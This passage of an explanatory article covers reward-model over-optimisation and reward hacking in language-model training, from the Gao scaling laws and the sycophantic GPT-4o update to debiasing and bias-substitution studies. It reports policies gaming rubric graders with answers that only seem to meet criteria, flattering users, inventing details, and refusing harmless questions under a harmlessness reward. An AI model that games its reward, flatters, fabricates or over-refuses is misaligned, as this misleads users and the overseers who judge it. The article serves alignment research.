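If no training clip shows a speed above 2, the second term doesn't affect the fit, and a weight penalty will push its weight towards zero. Without that term, the learned reward at a speed of 100 is 100, but the true reward is −94, so regularisation makes the extrapolation worse in this case.

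The learned reward may be as likely to fall as to rise in a direction that the data don't cover, but a policy can exploit it if it rises in just one such direction. With ten of these directions and independent, even odds in each, the chance that the reward rises in at least one is 99.9%. The robot arm that spun much faster than in any recorded run had found a direction in which the learned reward rose.

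Language reward models probably don't fail in quite this way. Most recent ones use smooth activations and usually rescale the final internal state to a standard size before computing the score, which caps the reward. But an unfamiliar answer can still score close to that cap.

### Training a fresh policy on a finished reward model

In the usual method for robots and games, the reward model and the policy learn together, and researchers judge the result by how well the policy performs. This can hide a poor reward model. Each version of the reward model only has to improve the current policy, so the final version can be wrong about situations that the policy has already learned to avoid.

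In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new, randomly initialised policy on it. They computed the preferences from a known reward using the Bradley-Terry formula, and scored the new policy on that same reward.

One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five fresh policies on each reward model. As the original policy trained longer, it performed better, but the fresh policies performed worse.

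They think this is because a better original policy gives the judge mostly good behaviour to compare. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips had high true rewards, so the reward model was trained on little of the clumsy movement a new policy starts with, or of the transition from bad movement to good.

The other test used a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy seldom left that room, so the data contained little about the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes gave the outer room spuriously high rewards. Some fresh policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original.

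McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward can't train a new policy, the method that produced it has learned a policy and not really a reward function. That may be enough for someone who only wants the original policy, but not for a developer who plans to reuse the reward model with a newer or larger policy.

Both environments were simple, and the researchers warn that remedies that work in them may not work at a larger scale. Training the original policy for longer had no clear effect in the grid worlds, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general either. But the test needs no new preference data, and it can reveal failures that held-out accuracy misses.

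### How the loss grows with optimisation

The standard measurements of this problem in language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and tracked the gold model's score for the policy's answers.

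The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score roughly followed

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the size and training of the reward model. With best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b. The researchers fitted this formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

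Larger reward models and more data each delayed or softened the decline. A KL penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data but stop being better beyond a certain length. They also considered that selecting for a high score favours answers the reward model overrates by chance. If these errors are random and fairly well behaved, however, this should only slow the gold score's rise, so it can't explain the fall.

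Researchers have since found similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training reward came from written grading criteria instead of a learned reward model. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training measure kept rising to 72%.

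The true reward doesn't always decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) showing that, depending on the conditions, it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the true reward levelled off. By the end of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score hardly dropped. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty.

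All these experiments use another model to measure quality. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up can't show the further loss when labels don't match what people want.

### Equal accuracy, different failures

Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model works for some uses. *RewardBench 2* reports that the benchmark scores of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from 16 candidates. But when the researchers trained policies on 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all, typically because they had started from a different model than the policy had.

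Wang and colleagues trained two reward models, one from a small Qwen model and one from a small Llama model, on comparisons from the same collection. Both correctly predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences. The researchers then trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each reward model. They asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions, along with questions about 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns.

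| Policy | Answers real questions correctly | Leaves real questions unanswered | Invents details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen reward | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen reward | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama reward | 21% | 67% | 17% |
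| Llama, trained on the Llama reward | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The policies' behaviour depended mostly on the reward model. With the Qwen reward, both policies invented details almost every time. With the Llama reward, they often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Neither tendency shows in the 79.8% figure.

Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model already scored invented details above honest uncertainty in answers from the untrained policies, by 0.46 standard deviations for one policy and 0.73 for the other. A developer who had tested that comparison could have predicted the result of training.

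Both reward models also failed to penalise wrong answers that agreed with the user, even though their gold scores were much lower. Yet reinforcement learning didn't make the policies more likely to agree with users. When a reward model gives good and bad behaviour the same score, training leaves the bad behaviour in place but doesn't push the policy towards it.

The experiment doesn't show that pretraining alone caused the difference. To equalise accuracy, the researchers trained the Qwen reward model on 3,000 comparisons and the Llama one on 20,000. They also used only one reward model from each family for reinforcement learning, so part of the difference could come from the random seed.

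### Errors that averaging and retraining don't remove

An error is systematic if the same learning process tends to produce it every time. Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce errors that are not systematic. Suppose a developer trains five reward models for the 1,000 responses, and each gives a score of 10 to a different bad response and 1 to every other response. Each of the five bad responses then has an average score of (10 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 2.8. With β = 1, a policy trained on the average scores produces one of these five responses about 3% of the time, whereas a policy trained on a single reward model produces that model's bad response 89% of the time.

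Best-of-n sampling would still choose a bad response whenever it sampled one, since the average score of 2.8 is more than 1. Taking the median would fix this, because four of the five models score each bad response 1. But neither the average nor the median helps when all five models share an error, as the ensembles that rewarded lists did.

Changing the training method doesn't fix an error in the reward. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward model that gives high scores for refusing harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yogurt. Every training method compared produced policies that refused such questions when harmlessness had a high weight. A different reward model penalised the same refusals. The problem didn't arise on a set of only harmful prompts, where refusing is correct, so a test on those prompts alone would have missed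 it.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers can correct individual errors, because once a policy gives the bad response 89% of the time, judges will see it and mark it down. But if the next reward model is trained from the same base model with the same settings, it may well overrate some other response for the same reason.

Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining. If the constants stay the same in every round, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. Going from one round to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues that also found diminishing gains.

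*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly retrained a reward model to predict an expert model's scores. When the reward model learned only from the scores, over-optimisation set in within 200 training steps in every round. Over-optimisation can therefore return after retraining, though the underlying error may not have been the same each time. The reward model was more robust when it also learned from the expert's written comments.

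Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and a reward model that keep adapting to each other may settle into a shared blind spot. New comparisons would correct it only if the judges could see the fault and the learner's inductive bias let the reward model represent it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

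OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

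Changing the weights used to combine rewards can suddenly change a policy's behaviour, even if each reward stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer 1 point less than a frank one, and the ratings give it 2 points more. If the ratings are added to the main signal with a weight of 0.4, the frank answer scores 0.2 higher overall, but with a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave its reward signals.

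The update had also passed its tests. Results on OpenAI's standard evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial wasn't an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on much the same kind of approval.

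The case is good evidence that a reward can look fine in testing and still produce behaviour its developers don't want, but it is weak evidence about inductive bias. If users gave more thumbs-up to flattery, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would also have rewarded flattery. The fault would then lie in the choice of feedback or its weight, and a different prior, function class or base model would not have fixed it.

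Inductive bias may still have contributed. The ratings might have fitted both "reward helpful answers" and "reward agreeable answers", and the reward model might have learned the second. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train different reward models on the same ratings and compare the resulting policies. OpenAI doesn't describe such an experiment in its account. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part".

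## Which methods steer the choice of reward function, and what do they cost?

When several reward functions fit the same preferences, developers can influence which one training returns. They can add different comparisons, change the training objective, give some comparisons more weight or write down the criteria. Each method adds an inductive bias, which helps only if the developer's assumption about what people want is right.

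### Adding comparisons that separate two features

Accuracy and length rise together in the ten thousand pairs, and the most direct remedy is to add pairs in which they don't. Developers can make these counterfactual pairs by rewriting an answer so that only one property changes. If the rewrite adds an error but keeps the length, the original should win. If it adds words but no information, the two answers should tie.

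Data like this can improve a policy while hardly changing the reward model's test score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on similarly worded instructions that call for different answers. In this single run, the reward model's accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting policy more useful (57.8% against 50.9%).

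To train on a tie, a developer labels each answer as the winner half the time. If m is the difference in reward between the two answers, the loss is

loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is smallest when m = 0. In the two-weight example, equally accurate answers that differ by 10 words have m = 10w_l, so the tie loss is smallest when w_l = 0. The original pairs require w_a + 10w_l = 2. Only weights of (2, 0), which reward accuracy alone, satisfy both.

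Gradient descent may take a long time to get there. The slope of the tie loss with respect to w_l is

½ × tanh(m/2) × difference in length

If 1% of the training pairs were ties of this kind, training with the earlier step size of 0.01 would need roughly 32,000 steps to rank a correct short answer above a wrong long one. That is about four times as many as when 1% of the pairs compare two such answers directly. If the tied answers differed by 100 words instead of 10, training would need about 1,600 steps.

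Some ties are therefore much more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) rank ties by how much each should reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, after accounting for how the rest of the data will counteract the change. A simpler version ranks them by the size of m, which requires only the model's scores. They prove that this ranking is the best on average among those that use only m, if the differences between tied answers follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as the spurious differences in the original data.

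They tested both versions on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained to recommend hotels. The better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, predicted the better hotel in training but the worse one in the test. They made ties by swapping only those seven fields. The model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time with 500 ties chosen by the size of m, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In another task, the safe answer to a prompt usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. There, the model picked the safe answer 68.4% of the time with ties chosen by the size of m and 59.3% with random ties.

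In both tasks, the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and could change them without affecting quality. This is harder with length, because lengthening an answer may also make it explain more. Moya and colleagues leave how to construct reliable ties to future work.

Developers can also ask judges to compare new pairs of answers on which the candidate reward functions disagree. Suppose the only candidates are (2, 0), which rewards only accuracy, and (0, 0.2), which rewards only length. Another pair like the original ten thousand wouldn't help distinguish them, because both make the same prediction about it. But if a correct short answer competes with a wrong long one, the probability that a judge picks the correct answer is 88% under the first and 12% under the second. Each time a judge picks the correct answer, the odds in favour of the accuracy reward rise by a factor of about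 7.4, so three such choices turn even odds into about 400 to 1.

In practice, the candidates are usually members of an ensemble, and their disagreement doesn't reveal errors they all share. A developer who queried only where Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models disagreed might never have asked about the short summaries with few numbers that every member scored highly. Christiano and colleagues chose queries by disagreement in 2017 and found that doing so made performance worse on some tasks.

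### Changing what the reward model represents

Other methods leave the comparisons alone and add a term to the training loss. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train the reward model to minimise

L_preference + λ × L_debias

L_preference is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and λ sets how much the developer is willing to sacrifice fit in order to remove the bias. The second term is

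L_debias = average over pairs i of [log q(b_i | H_i) − average over pairs j of log q(b_j | H_i)]

Here b_i is the unwanted attribute of pair i, such as which answer is longer, and H_i is the reward model's final internal states for the two answers. A small extra network, q, learns to predict b from H. The bracket compares the probability that q gives to the pair's own attribute with the probability it gives, on average, to the attributes of all pairs in the batch. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign in front, but its explanation requires the sign used here.)

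Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half the pairs. If q assigns 90% probability to the correct half for each pair, L_debias is log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1), or about 1.1. If H contains no information about length, q does no better than chance and L_debias is 0. Training alternates between improving q and changing the reward model so that q does worse. When q is accurate, L_debias estimates an upper limit on the mutual information between H and b. Mutual information measures any kind of statistical dependence, whereas a penalty on correlation alone could miss a reward that rises with length up to 200 words and then falls.

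Li and colleagues report that their method removed biases towards length, formatting and agreement with the user better than earlier ones, and that it also improved the policies. They use "inductive bias" to mean a spurious feature. No method could remove inductive bias in the wider sense and still predict anything about new answers.

The penalty would not help with the original ten thousand pairs. The longer answer wins every time, so b is the same for every pair and L_debias is zero whatever the model has learned. If b recorded the exact gap in length instead, and the gap in accuracy were always proportional to it, removing information about length would also remove information about accuracy. The method needs some pairs in which the gap in accuracy does not follow the gap in length.

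A penalty from Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, has almost the opposite purpose. It preserves information in the internal states by minimising

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The reward model keeps the base model's word-predicting layer alongside the new scoring layer, and both layers use the same internal states. The scoring layer starts with random weights, so training it could distort what the base model learned from text. A larger α better protects the pretrained representations, which helps if they are a better guide to new cases than the ones preference training would produce. But it may also preserve the base model's leanings, as it may have done in the Gemma and Llama reward models that still differed in values after more than 630,000 comparisons.

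Some methods separate the reward into two parts. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains one output layer to track response length and another to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then use only the second layer. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this reduced the reward's correlation with length to nearly zero and mostly preserved its accuracy in predicting preferences.

The two-layer method did less well in a later test by Bu and colleagues (2025), which also examined length balancing, a method that adjusts the preference data so that longer answers have no advantage. Lamparth and colleagues report that both methods lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where judges favoured the longer answer.

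Causal methods try more generally to separate the features that cause judges to prefer an answer from those that only accompany them. Records of choices alone can't fully identify which features are which. In the ten thousand pairs, accuracy and length have the same statistical relationship to the choices, so a network that splits its internal states into "causal" and "non-causal" parts could put either feature in either part. Researchers have to add something to tell the two apart, such as counterfactual pairs or an assumption about which features matter.

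### Giving some comparisons more weight

Developers who don't know which feature is causing trouble may still have a benchmark on which the reward model does badly. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses such a benchmark to decide how much weight to give each existing comparison.

They first train a reward model normally, then sample many slightly altered versions of its weights that still fit the preferences fairly well. For each training pair, they calculate

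susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

If the versions that fit a pair better tend to do worse on the benchmark, the covariance is negative and the susceptibility is positive, so giving that pair more weight should raise the benchmark loss. The researchers choose the changes they want in several benchmark losses, calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should produce them, and retrain the reward model with the new weights.

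Their benchmark was RM-Bench, which presents each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in Hard ones. The researchers aimed to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones, first for the whole benchmark and then separately for five subject areas. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and about 75,000 comparisons.

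| Accuracy on | Original weights | One target for the whole benchmark | Separate targets for five areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy comparisons | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal comparisons | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard comparisons | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Easy comparisons on safety questions that deserve an answer | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the single target, the gain on Hard comparisons almost exactly matched the loss on Easy ones, as one would expect if the reward model stopped using style without getting better at judging content. The gap between Easy and Hard fell from about 61 points to zero on chat questions but hardly changed on code. The original model chose the correct code only 52% of the time when the styles matched, so it probably had little besides style to judge code by.

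The largest side effect was on safety questions that sound dangerous but should be answered. Wang and colleagues traced much of it to 2,112 training pairs in which the judge had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had reduced their average weight to 0.27, apparently because it was discouraging long answers. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the loss on Easy safety comparisons shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. An advantage of the method is that developers can look up which comparisons it has discounted.

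The researchers also reverse some of the judges' preferences. When a calculated weight is negative, they swap the preferred and rejected answers. They did this for 5.3% of pairs with the single target and 18.1% with the separate ones. The method assumes that the benchmark is a better guide to what people want than those judgements are.

The target and the main test both came from RM-Bench, so the improvement on it isn't independent evidence. The score on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, and the researchers had consulted that benchmark when choosing their settings. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The same weights raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 16.0 and 13.6 points for smaller and larger Gemma models, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model. Which comparisons mislead a reward model seems to depend partly on the base model.

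### Writing the criteria down

Developers can also state their assumptions in words. Some reward models reason in text before they give a score, so they can apply written principles or a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each). "Prefer the more accurate answer" and "prefer the longer answer" both fit the ten thousand pairs, but a person who reads them can reject the second.

Someone still has to check the principles that a program extracts from people's preferences, because the program could easily return one that favours longer answers. When Findeis and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues cite, had a language model apply such a principle, the model reproduced 57.1% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in another data set.

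Rubrics can also reintroduce a bias towards length. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, while criteria that reward leaving something out had no such connection with length. Judges who hadn't seen the rubric rated the trained policy's answers about one point higher than the original model's for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. These results come from a single training run.

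The model that applies the rubric can make mistakes too. In the same study, a weak model checked whether answers met the criteria. A stronger panel of judges rejected some of the criteria that the weak model had newly marked as met, and the share it rejected rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. The policy had learned to write answers that partly met a criterion or only seemed to.

Written comments can still help when added to scores, as they did in the experiment that repeatedly retrained a reward model on an expert model's judgements. A rubric also makes the developer's assumptions easier to inspect. But a policy can exploit whatever the criteria omit, and over-optimisation also occurred with the written criteria in *Rubric Dropout*.

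### When removing one bias strengthens another

Most of these methods target a feature that someone has identified as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one such feature can lead a policy to exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. This can happen when a reward model relies on several spurious features that are positively or negatively correlated with one another.

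A simplified version of their mathematics shows how. Suppose a learned reward gives a weight of 1 to length and 1 to confident wording, both measured in standard deviations of the starting model's answers. Longer answers tend to sound less confident, because hedging takes words, so the correlation between the two features is −0.5. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution and β is 1, training with a KL penalty raises the average of each feature by

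its own weight + correlation × the other feature's weight

Confidence therefore rises by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the developer removes length from the reward, confidence rises by 1. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length no longer lowers confidence.

| Correlation between length and confidence in the starting model | Rise in confidence before removing length | Rise in confidence after removing length |
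|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The same change to the reward increases overconfidence in the first row, doesn't affect it in the second and reduces it in the third. The rows differ only in the starting policy, so scoring a fixed set of answers with the two reward functions can't show which row applies.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They construct four starting policies that share the same reward model, the same correction and every result on a fixed test set, even if the test includes the true reward. After training, one policy improves cleanly, another improves but exploits a different spurious feature more, a third shifts to a different feature without improving, and the last gets worse without shifting. The proof shows that a fixed test can't rule out substitution, but it doesn't show how often substitution happens.

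They also prove that developers can tell these outcomes apart by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined. But the developers would have to measure the true reward and every other spurious feature in the policies' answers, and no one has a complete list of spurious features.

### Does substitution happen in practice?

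To test for it, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama policies with 3 billion parameters on a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four policies at each setting.

| Measure | No length penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
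| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Reinforcement learning without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty must have caused both changes. Agreement with users did not change significantly.

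This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that a multiple-choice test misses, but weaker evidence that the policy gave up length to exploit the reward model's preference for confident answers. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty might have lowered accuracy for some other reason, and the researchers didn't test directly whether the reward model's preference drove the change. They also didn't count refusals. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the 41% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%.

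Length and agreement with the user seem to be linked in practice, though not always in the same direction. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This suggests that penalising length could encourage flattery. But in a study by Beigi and colleagues (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, training a policy to exploit either length or agreement increased both. A developer would have to measure the link in their own policy.

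Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length. One, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the score. When answers to all the test prompts were pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One Skywork model went from a mild preference for longer answers to a stronger preference for shorter ones.

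The correlation across prompts is a poor target because it depends partly on C(x), the arbitrary constant for each prompt. A correction can remove a harmless pattern in these constants while adding a bias within prompts that affects which answer wins.

The other correction, the projection method from *One Bias After Another*, brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models. In best-of-64 sampling on general instructions, four of the five corrected models selected better answers than before, winning between 51.5% and 54.4% of length-adjusted comparisons. The corrected AllenAI model won only 46.2%. Neither re-test measured other spurious features, so the failures could be due to substitution or to too much correction.

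Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the reviewers' own re-tests. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't measure other spurious features in the policies' answers, and 13 didn't measure the effect on policy quality. The methods may have worked, but their published results can't show whether they removed a bias or exchanged it for another.

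### How the other methods fare

Patterning is open to this objection because Wang and colleagues tested it only on fixed comparisons. The drop in accuracy on safety questions does show that discouraging one feature can cause errors elsewhere. But they found the drop because RM-Bench happened to include such questions, and they would have missed a side effect outside the benchmark. The method could in principle also target losses for confidence or flattery, but it can only target biases that someone has thought to test.

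An information penalty on length has a similar limit. It removes information about length from the reward model's internal states, but the model can still use confidence, formatting or anything else that b doesn't record. Developers could add more attributes to b, but if those attributes also carry information about quality, the reward model would lose more of what it needs to judge answers.

Ties can vary several spurious features at once, as with the seven hotel fields, which leaves the learner fewer other spurious features to rely on. Moya and colleagues tested this use of ties by reversing the link between spurious features and quality, which is a harder test than ordinary held-out comparisons. But they measured accuracy on prepared pairs and didn't test a policy that writes its own answers, where features that the ties didn't vary could matter.

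Active queries and the hidden-state penalty don't suppress a named feature, so the substitution argument doesn't directly apply to them. They can still leave a policy with another bias to exploit, and developers would need to examine the policy's answers to find it.

Even a method that removes exactly the feature it targets can return the wrong reward function. Suppose the judges of the ten thousand pairs did value detail, and their true weights were (1, 0.1). A developer who assumed that length was irrelevant and added ties would get (2, 0). That reward function predicts that the judges would prefer a correct short answer to a wrong long one 88% of the time, when they would actually choose each half the time. If the developer had shown the tied answers to the judges instead of assuming they were equally good, the judges would have picked the longer one about 73% of the time, which would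 have made the mistake obvious.
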